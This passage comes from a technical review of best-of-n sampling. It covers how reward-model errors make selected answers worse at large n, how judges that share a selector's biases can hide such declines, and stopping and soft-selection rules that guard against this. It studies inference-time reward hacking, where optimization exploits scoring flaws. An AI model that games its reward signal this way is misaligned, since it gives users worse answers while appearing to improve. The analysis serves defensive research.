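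Without the oracle, the gains are small. Across the 16 single-answer runs, AlpacaEval results had a standard deviation of 0.88 points, and the best run beat the worst by 2.8. The gain of 0.8 points is less than one standard deviation, and the gain of 2.0 is smaller than the gap between the best and worst runs. Song and colleagues conclude that drawing more samples alone doesn't improve best-of-n. For these two selectors, gains on AlpacaEval had therefore stopped by n = 16 or were too small to detect. The curve ends there, so a slow rise or a later fall would not appear.

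The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Many users use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, instead of sampling. With this language model, greedy decoding scored 26.8% on AlpacaEval, 2.4 points below the average sampled answer. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult, mostly technical prompts, it scored 23.5%, while the average sampled answer scored only 18.4%. Best-of-n would have to gain about five points there to match greedy decoding. Song and colleagues did not run best-of-n on Arena-Hard, so the number of samples needed is unknown.

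Results on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, also do not establish the stopping point. Raman and colleagues used its prompts to test AdaBoN, but they measured success by the selector's own score. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses GPT-4 as a separate judge, but it tests ARGS, a different method in which a reward model steers the choice of each token. As steering strength increased from 0.5 to 2, the average reward rose, but the share of answers that won or tied fell below 40%. Tightly capping the reward for each token prevented the fall. The experiment shows that over-optimization occurs on these prompts, but steering strength cannot easily be converted into n.

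None of these studies plots judged quality against n for best-of-n sampling on Arena-Hard, HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback (a large collection of prompts and model answers with GPT-4 ratings). Other experiments would be needed to find where gains level off on those benchmarks.

### What reward-model benchmarks predict

If full curves are scarce, a developer might hope to predict them from a reward model's score on a standard test. *RewardBench 2* (2025) typically gives a reward model one good answer and three worse ones and checks whether the good one scores highest. *RMB* (2024) has a similar best-of-n test, which checks whether the model scores one winning answer above every answer in a list of losing ones. These tests are closer to best-of-n sampling than older two-answer comparisons are, because overrating any one of several bad answers is enough to fail an item.

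*RewardBench 2* reports a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' average scores on the benchmark and the average quality of the answers they selected on other tasks. Most of the tasks it discusses have checkable answers, such as GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+. Scores on the benchmark's factuality part had the highest correlation, and scores on the mathematics part were especially informative about mathematics and programming. Correlations were lower for IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, and PopQA, which asks factual questions. *RM-Bench* (2024) also finds that better benchmark scores go with larger best-of-n gains, again on mathematics and programming.

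*RMB* provides evidence closer to human preferences. Its ranking of reward models correlates positively with their ranking on external alignment benchmarks. Its best-of-n test generally predicted the external ranking better than its pairwise test did. The original RewardBench, which also used pairs, predicted it poorly.

These correlations help a developer choose a reward model but not a value of n. A reward model can outperform the others at n = 16 and still be the first whose selected answers get worse as n rises to 1,000. Tests with only a few candidates can also miss faults that are confined to the top 1% of scores and matter mainly at large n. An average over domains can hide weaknesses too, as PPE's quantile results suggested.

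### How judge errors hide or create a plateau

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the selector can completely hide a drop in accuracy. In the earlier example in which the top 1% of answers were all wrong, accuracy fell to 8% at n = 256, but a judge with exactly the same fault would prefer the selected answer to a fresh one 99.6% of the time.

Real judges share only some of a selector's errors, but the overlap can be hard to see. In the two studies with a reference model as judge, the selectors learned from the judge's verdicts. Their curves therefore measure how well a selector imitates that judge, and any mistake the selector learned from the judge counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people want. People could stop seeing improvement before the measured peak.

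Training experiments have the same difficulty. *AERO* (2026), which proposes a way to choose preference labels during training, uses the same Skywork reward model to supply labels and to run its main evaluation, so it adds AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard as outside checks. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, its method had the highest raw win rate. After the benchmark's standard correction for length and markdown formatting, the methods' confidence intervals overlapped substantially, and the original model ranked above two of the trained ones. Best-of-n could show similar false progress if the selector and the judge both give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers.

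Style corrections can also be too strong. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) explains that length control adjusts the win rate for the difference in length between the two answers. If a selector tends to pick longer answers as n grows, partly because they contain more useful detail, the correction may remove some of the real improvement along with the bias. The adjusted curve would then flatten too early. This could have contributed to the flat AlpacaEval curve from Song and colleagues, who used the length-controlled metric. Plotting the raw win rate and average answer length at each n would help show whether the correction caused the flattening.

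Random judging errors also lower the ceiling. If a judge reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, a true win rate w becomes 0.2 + 0.6w. If the selector and the judge otherwise agree fully, the win rate against a fresh answer is 68% at n = 4, 76% at n = 16 and 79% at n = 64, and it can never pass 80%. The curve looks like that of a mediocre selector reaching its limit, even though the selector is perfect. Asking the judge about the same pairs twice would expose random errors, because its verdicts would often change, but it would not expose a stable preference for long answers.

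The best safeguard is to have people judge a sample of answers at several values of n. WebGPT includes such a check up to n = 64, but the newer curves rely entirely on model judges.

### Whether the studies share a stopping point

The table lists the best-of-n experiments in which something other than the selector's own score measured quality, leaving out the small film-review test.

| Study | Language model | Selector | Judge | Largest n | Where gains stopped |
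|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3 type, 1.2B and 6B | 3M to 3B reward models | 6B reward model | 60,000 | Depends on the selector; peaks shown in plots |
| Aouad and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.6B to 4B reward models | 70B reward model | 8,192 | Main results give the height of the peak, not its n |
| Hsu and colleagues, AlpacaFarm | Pythia-1.4B | Llama-RM, 3B | Alpaca-RM | 1,024 | Fell before 1,024; turning point shown in plots |
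| Song and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ArmoRM, FsfairX | GPT-4-Turbo | 16 | Little or no further gain by 16 |

These results don't support a common range. The only stopping point specified in a study's text is an upper limit of n = 16. That experiment tested no larger n, and its gains were barely larger than the noise. The AlpacaFarm decline started somewhere below n = 1,024, with a much smaller language model and a different kind of judge. Under the formula from Gao and colleagues, both results could come from the same kind of curve, because selectors that peak at n = 25 and n = 1,400 differ by less than a factor of two in α/β.

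## Rules for stopping earlier or selecting less greedily

Since no single n suits every prompt, language model and reward model, researchers have looked for rules that limit the damage from bad scores. Some rules reduce the number of answers drawn, while others keep that number the same but don't always select the answer with the highest score. Choosing less greedily from a large pool often gives nearly the same result as best-of-n with a small n.

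### Tail-tension stopping

Yano and colleagues turn their crossover formula into a stopping rule that needs only the scores. It works as follows.

1. Draw 32 answers and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores. Treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones.
3. If the lower distribution has the wider spread, calculate the crossover n* from the two means and spreads. Stop if the number of answers drawn has already reached n*.
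4. Otherwise draw another answer and repeat from step 2, up to the planned budget.

The minimum of 32 is there because the extreme value approximation is unreliable for small samples. At n = 32 it was still off by 3 to 4% on average.

The estimate of n* is very sensitive to the fitted standard deviations. For GSM8K answers by Llama-3-8B, scored by Skywork's 1.7B model, the published means and variances give an n* of about 280. If the larger standard deviation were 2.1 instead of 2.3, n* would be about 10,000, and if it were 2.5, about 46. With 16 answers in each group, a standard deviation has a standard error of roughly 18%, even if we know which answers belong to which group. The rule also stops the first time the estimate falls below the current n, so an estimate that is too low by chance ends the search permanently, while one that is too high only delays stopping.

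The table shows the results with a budget of 8,192 answers. The last column covers only the cases in which Yano and colleagues identified reward hacking.

| Reward model | Samples saved | Accuracy, all cases (plain, with stopping) | Accuracy, hacking cases (plain, with stopping) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 27.6% | 37.3%, 37.3% | 3.7%, 7.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 21.0% | 37.5%, 37.6% | 17.9%, 20.0% |
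| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 27.9% | 39.5%, 39.4% | 4.9%, 8.6% |
| Allen Institute 8B | 32.0% | 34.3%, 35.0% | 5.7%, 11.6% |

In the hacking cases, the rule recovered between 25% and 45% of the accuracy lost since the peak. It probably didn't recover more partly because accuracy starts to fall well before n*, so the rule stops too late even when the fit is right. On RAMO's scores, the rule also beat plain best-of-n in the hacking cases, with far fewer samples. It brought no gain where accuracy rose steadily.

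The accuracy curves are nearly flat at this point, so a smaller fixed n would also save samples with little loss of accuracy. We can compare the rule with plain best-of-n at the same average number of samples by interpolating between the published values. With a budget of 8,192, the rule leads by less than 0.2 points for the three Skywork models and by 0.8 points for the Allen Institute model. With a budget of 512, the two methods differ by less than 0.1 points for all four models.

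### When the two components are mislabeled

The rule assumes that correct answers score higher on average, but in 11% of cases incorrect answers had the higher mean. If the incorrect answers also have the wider spread, the rule never stops early, and accuracy declines as it does with plain best-of-n. If the correct answers have the wider spread, accuracy would first fall and then recover at large n, but the rule may stop before the recovery. This second situation occurred in 1.4% of cases.

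Yano and colleagues suggest stopping early only if the two means differ by at least 1. This reduces the harmful cases from 1.4% to 0.4% of the total, but it also reduces the cases in which stopping should help from 71% to 57%. Reward models score on different scales, however, so a gap of 1 may be large for one model and small for another.

These percentages come from answers already marked as correct or incorrect. A user has only the fitted components, which may not correspond to correct and incorrect answers. If a language model solves a problem 1% of the time, 32 samples contain no correct answer 72% of the time. In those cases, both components describe wrong answers, and the rule can stop before a correct one appears.

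Skewed scores can also trigger the rule. When a single group of scores has a long lower tail, a mixture of two normals tends to fit it with a narrow component near the top and a wide one below, the pattern that lets the rule stop sampling. On GSM8K with Llama-3-8B, the scores for correct answers and the scores for incorrect answers each had a long lower tail under five of the six reward models. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that distributions without two clear peaks, or far from normal, need further study.

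### Stopping when another sample costs more than it adds

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, weigh the cost of another answer against the expected improvement in score. If we know the score distribution and each answer costs c, measured in the same units as the score, the best policy is to stop at the first score above a threshold z that solves

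E[max(S − z, 0)] = c,

where S is the score of a fresh answer. The left side is the average amount by which one more answer would beat a current best of z. The search therefore takes 1/Pr(S > z) answers on average, which depends heavily on the tail.

| Cost per answer | Uniform (0 to 1) | Normal (s.d. 1) | Exponential (mean 1) | Pareto (index 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 38 | 100 | 10,000 |
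| 0.001 | 22 | about 300 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

This rule needs no correct answers to compare against, only a penalty for each sample. It saves compute when the scores are bounded or light-tailed, because sampling ends soon after the score stops improving. But it treats a higher score as a better answer. If the heavy tail comes from scoring errors, the rule draws the most samples in the cases where extra samples make the chosen answer worse.

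In practice the method has to learn the score distribution during the search. Yano and colleagues tested five variants, two with a fixed penalty per answer (0.001 and 0.0002) and three with a target acceptance rate (90%, 95% and 99%). They found the following accuracies at the same average number of samples.

| Average samples | Tail-tension stopping | Best of the five cost-based variants |
|---|---|---|
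| 32 | 31.6% | 31.8% |
| 128 | 32.7% | 32.6% |
| 1,024 | 33.9% | 32.2% |

The methods are about equal up to 128 samples, and tail-tension stopping is ahead at 1,024. That lead is weak evidence about how well the cost-based variants work as stopping rules, since they are designed to stop once the expected gain is small. The comparison also leaves out plain best-of-n, so it can't show whether either method is better than a fixed n that uses the same compute on average.

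### Setting a limit with labeled answers

Gui and colleagues instead set the limit using labeled answers. They calculate the tail excess on half of the prompts. If it is negative, meaning that the top-scoring answers are less accurate than average, they use whichever n among 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 gives the highest accuracy on those prompts. Otherwise they keep n at 32. They measure the gain on the other half of the prompts.

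Over all 65 combinations of task and reward model, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points compared with best-of-32 (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68). On the six combinations with a negative tail excess, the average gain was 9.24 points. Spread over all 65 combinations, those six gains come to 0.85 points, so they account for essentially the whole improvement, and average accuracy on the other 59 barely changed.

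Gui and colleagues also tested soft selection, which picks an answer at random but favors those with higher scores. It gained 9.16 points on the six bad combinations and 0.68 points overall (−0.03 to 1.56), which implies an average loss of about 0.2 points on the other 59. The two rules differed by only 0.17 points overall, and the interval for that difference included zero.

With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, accuracy was highest at n = 1, so following the rule means not using the reward model at all. This makes the gains on the bad combinations look less useful, since someone with enough labeled answers to discover this could also look for a better reward model.

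HedgeTune, which Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, also needs validation data. It tunes how strongly a rule selects for high scores, on the assumption that true quality rises to a single peak and then falls. For best-of-n, if we treat n as continuous, the peak satisfies

Cov(Q(U), ln U) = 0,

where U is the score quantile of the returned answer and Q is the calibration curve. Before the peak, returned answers with higher ranks tend to be better, so a larger n helps. After it, they tend to be worse. In the example where the top 1% of answers were all wrong, the condition gives n = 9.5, which agrees with the equal accuracies at n = 9 and n = 10. With few labeled answers the estimate will be rough. However, a flat peak makes this less serious, since a moderately wrong n then costs little accuracy.

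Gui and colleagues can estimate the best n without labels in one special case. If half the answers are correct and the scoring error has a Student-t distribution with tail index ν, the best n is close to 1/Pr(T > √ν), where T is a standard Student-t variable. This gives 4, 11 and 26 for ν = 1, 3 and 5, compared with exact values of 5, 11 and 22 to 24. The approximation requires errors that are large relative to differences in quality. A user would also need to know the tail index of the error, but can observe only the scores, which combine quality and error.

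### Soft best-of-n and inference-time pessimism

Soft best-of-n draws n answers and returns one at random, with a probability proportional to

e^(s/λ),

where s is the answer's score and λ is a temperature. A very small λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives a random answer. With unlimited samples, these weights maximize the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the original language model.

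Inference-time pessimism, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replaces the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily. The weights then rise in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially. They are proportional to

max(s − z, 0),

as long as λ is small enough for some answers to get no weight. The threshold z solves E[max(S − z, 0)] = λ. This is the same equation that sets the threshold in cost-based stopping, with λ in place of the price of a sample. Cost-based stopping returns the first answer above the threshold, while pessimism also favors answers further above it.

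Gui and colleagues describe pessimism as scaling-monotone, meaning that drawing more samples should not make the result worse, because λ fixes the target distribution and a larger n only approximates it more closely. As long as scores have a finite mean, the highest score's share of the total weight shrinks toward zero as n grows, so a single extreme error can't dominate the result.

Exponential weights don't give this protection when scores have a power-law tail. The gap between the two highest scores keeps growing with n, so the highest-scoring answer eventually gets almost all the weight, whatever the value of λ. For the earlier example in which 30% of answers were correct, the table compares the accuracy of the two softer rules with unlimited samples to that of plain best-of-n.

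| Rule | Normal error | Student-t error (index 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 70% | 53% |
| Best-of-64 | 82% | 48% |
| Best-of-1,000,000 | 99% | 31% |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 1 | 54% | 30% |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 0.5 | 76% | 30% |
| Pessimism, z = 0 | 54% | 49% |
| Pessimism, z = 1 | 67% | 52% |
| Pessimism, z = 2 | 81% | 49% |

With Student-t errors, pessimism keeps accuracy near the best that plain best-of-n reaches at any n. With normal errors, it misses gains that plain best-of-n would have made, and at z = 0 its accuracy is 28 points lower than that of best-of-64.

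The guarantee also holds only for a fixed λ. A smaller λ raises the threshold, and at z = 10, accuracy with Student-t errors is only about 35%. Pessimism therefore requires the user to choose λ instead of n. It runs without labels, but the user needs them to tell which λ is safe.

If scores are bounded, soft best-of-n also converges to a fixed distribution as n grows, but n may have to be very large. Hsu and colleagues find that the necessary n grows like e^(1/λ), which is about 22,000 when λ = 0.1 and scores range from 0 to 1. At smaller n, soft best-of-n can behave much like plain best-of-n.

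The soft rule that Gui and colleagues tested replaces each score with its quantile among the candidates. An answer at quantile u gets weight e^(βu), where β controls how strongly the rule favors high ranks. As u drops just below 1, this weight falls at almost the same rate as the best-of-n weight u^(n−1) with n = β. In the example where the top 1% of answers were wrong, soft selection from a very large pool gives accuracies of 81%, 51% and 8% for β = 10, 64 and 256. Plain best-of-n with n = β gives the same accuracies after rounding.

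This probably explains why soft selection and the limit on n gained almost the same amount on the six bad combinations. It also suggests that the limit is usually the better choice, because best-of-10 needs ten answers, while soft selection with β = 10 needs a much larger pool to have the same effect.

### Best-of-Tails

A fixed rule has to trade accuracy on prompts with reliable scores against protection on the others. Best-of-Tails, the method that Hsu and colleagues propose, tries to avoid this by moving between exponential and linear weights separately for each prompt. It first divides the scores by their maximum possible value, so that they lie between 0 and 1. It then estimates κ from the top scores with the Hill estimator and sets

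α = 1 + κ̂ / (κ̂ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts. Finally, it picks an answer with probability proportional to

[1 + (α − 1)s/λ]^(1/(α − 1)).

These weights become exponential as α approaches 1 and are linear at α = 2. Selection is cautious for a prompt with many scores near the ceiling, which has a large κ̂, and more aggressive for a prompt with few.

The earlier Hill estimator example had four scores, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. If these are the only candidates and λ = 0.1, the rules choose among them with the following probabilities.

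| Rule | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft best-of-n (α near 1) | 54% | 33% | 12% | 2% |
| Best-of-Tails, α = 1.1 | 42% | 33% | 19% | 6% |
| Best-of-Tails, α = 1.5 | 32% | 29% | 24% | 15% |
| Linear weights (α = 2) | 29% | 27% | 25% | 19% |

The median prompt gets α = 1.5, which here gives weights much closer to linear than to exponential. Because κ₀ is the median, about half the prompts get an α of 1.5 or more, even if the reward model is perfect.

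### The regret argument

Hsu and colleagues justify the switch with an upper bound on regret, the shortfall in true quality compared with an ideal selector. The part of the bound that depends on the selection rule is

2 exp(−nE[w] / max w) + ε√E[w²] / E[w] − gain.

Here w is the weight the rule gives an answer, and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error over ordinary answers. The first term measures how badly n samples approximate the target distribution. The second, the distortion term, grows when a rule concentrates its weight on a few answers. The last term is the increase in the average proxy score.

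Exponential weights are better at picking out high scores when κ is small and such scores are rare. When κ is large, many answers already score near the ceiling, so there is little left to gain. Hsu and colleagues calculate that the distortion from exponential weights then exceeds 1 by about 1/(4λ²κ), which grows very quickly as λ shrinks. For linear weights the excess is about 1/(4(λ + 1)²κ), which stays small. They conclude that linear weights are the better choice when κ is large.

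The formula for exponential weights is inaccurate when λ is small because it comes from a series expansion that drops higher powers of U, the gap between the score and the ceiling. In the model, the average of every power of U shrinks only like 1/κ, so the dropped terms matter as much as the ones kept. At κ = 100 and λ = 0.1, the formula gives a distortion of 1.25, while the exact value is 1.011. The true excess over 1 grows only with the logarithm of 1/λ.

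This correction greatly weakens the case for caution. With these settings, linear weights give the better bound once ε exceeds about 0.02 under the published formulas, but only once it exceeds about 0.5 when exact values are used. A reward model would have an error of 0.5 if it scored every answer 0.5 when true quality is always 0 or 1.

The bound also uses the average error over ordinary answers, whereas best-of-n depends on errors among the highest-scoring ones. Two reward models with the same ε and κ can make their errors on quite different answers. A successful experiment with Best-of-Tails would therefore be better evidence for the method than the regret argument.

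### Results on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH

Hsu and colleagues tested three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B and Mistral-7B) with four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. They used the GSM8K test set, a sample of 512 MATH problems, and about 200 college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They drew 4,096 answers per question and compared the rules for values of n from 1 to 1,024.

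In the reported experiments, plain and soft best-of-n improved accuracy at first and then lowered it as n grew. With pessimism, accuracy did not fall but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails was more accurate than all the other methods with Mistral-7B and Gemma-RM on MATH. It matched plain best-of-n with Llama-3-3B and Llama-RM on MMLU, and ended close to pessimism with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-RM on GSM8K. On AlpacaFarm, where plain best-of-n also declined, Best-of-Tails kept the judge's score high at large n.

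Hsu and colleagues show these accuracies in plots, so the size of each gain is hard to judge. On 200 MMLU questions, the margin of error is about 7 points. Their results also show steady declines under plain best-of-n, which two other studies did not find. Gui and colleagues found no supported downturn on GSM8K or MATH-500 when the reward models saw both question and answer, and Yano and colleagues found that average accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192. Differences in the reward models may explain much of this disagreement. If so, Best-of-Tails would have less to gain with the newer reward models.

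The method may avoid declines largely by limiting how selective it can be. As λ shrinks, the weights approach s^(1/(α − 1)), which is s² for the median prompt. On AlpacaFarm the median κ was 0.1. If the model for κ holds, the average score of the returned answer on a prompt with that κ can't exceed 0.23, however small λ is and however many answers the user draws. Best-of-8 reaches that level, and best-of-1,024 reaches 0.52.

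This limit comes from how the published algorithm normalizes the weights. The exact solution of the penalized problem subtracts a constant from every score before applying the formula, as pessimism does with its threshold z. Best-of-Tails instead divides the weights by their sum. The two methods are equivalent for exponential weights but not for the others. If the experiments normalized pessimism's weights the same way, that could partly explain why pessimism stopped improving early. A fair test would compare Best-of-Tails at n = 1,024 with plain best-of-n at its own best n, chosen on separate prompts.

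### Does the result depend on how scores are scaled?

The Hill estimate depends on the choice of ceiling, so an arbitrary decision about scaling could change which answers Best-of-Tails picks. Hsu and colleagues' choice of κ₀ partly addresses this problem, because if a different ceiling raises or lowers all the estimates by a similar factor, the median moves with them and α hardly changes.

Suppose one prompt has the four top scores used above and another has 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. With a ceiling of 1, the estimates are 1.39 and 0.41, and the values of α are 1.61 and 1.32. Raising the ceiling to 1.2 lowers the estimates to 0.66 and 0.32. If κ₀ stayed the same, α would fall to 1.42 and 1.26. Resetting κ₀ to the new median gives 1.57 and 1.40, which are closer to the original values overall.

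The reply only partly solves the problem. Scores near the ceiling change the most, so the gap between the two prompts still narrows. The temperature λ would also need rescaling, since dividing by a larger ceiling shrinks every score. Some reward models give mostly negative scores, as RAMO does on GSM8K, and dividing by a maximum doesn't bring those into the range from 0 to 1. The median also requires a representative set of prompts, so a user with a single prompt has to get κ₀ from somewhere else.

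Hsu and colleagues also suggest using the tail estimate to set n, by stopping early on light-tailed prompts and drawing more answers on heavy-tailed ones. Under their definition of κ, the opposite would usually make more sense, because the highest score levels off early when κ is large.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Caution, a method presented at ICLR 2026, lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. The idea is that reward models are less reliable on answers unlike those they were trained on. The method needs a collection of typical answers to measure familiarity, but it does not need answers labeled as correct or incorrect.

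Such a penalty can help a lot if the worst errors occur on unusual answers. Suppose 1% of answers are wrong but score highest, and the penalty removes 90% of them. That leaves about one such answer in a thousand, so these errors start to matter at around n = 1,000 instead of n = 100. If the penalty also removes 5% of sound answers at random, that does only about as much harm as drawing 5% fewer samples.

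But on hard problems, the correct answers may be the unfamiliar ones. A valid solution that a language model finds once in a hundred attempts may look unlike most of the other attempts, and penalizing it would remove the main benefit of a large n. The penalty would also do little about the reward model's errors on answers that look normal. For example, it might not catch the polished-looking wrong programs that several reward models favored on MBPP+.

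### Using how often an answer appears

Two methods from 2025 combine reward scores with answer frequency, so they work only when a program can tell whether two answers match, as with final results in mathematics. Majority of the Bests repeatedly draws subsets from the pool, runs best-of-m on each, and returns the answer selected most often. It can succeed even when best-of-m is usually wrong. For example, if best-of-m picks the correct answer 40% of the time and each of four wrong answers 15% of the time, the correct answer wins the vote once there are enough varied subsets.

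The vote fails if one wrong answer wins more often than the correct one, which can happen when the reward model consistently overrates a common mistake. The method also requires choosing m. A larger m uses more of the reward model's information but gives more influence to its errors at the top of the score distribution.

Best-of-Majority instead removes rare final answers before comparing scores. Suppose a user samples 100 responses and keeps only final answers that appear at least three times. A particular wrong answer with a 1% chance per sample passes this filter only 8% of the time, so it usually can't be selected even if its score is very high. A correct answer with a 10% chance per sample passes 99.8% of the time.

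A correct result with a probability of 1% also passes only 8% of the time, although pass@100 for that problem is 63%. Frequency rules therefore protect against rare errors but also filter out rare correct answers, which a large n is meant to find. This does little harm on problems that the language model already solves fairly often, but on the hardest problems, plain best-of-n with a reliable reward model would do better.
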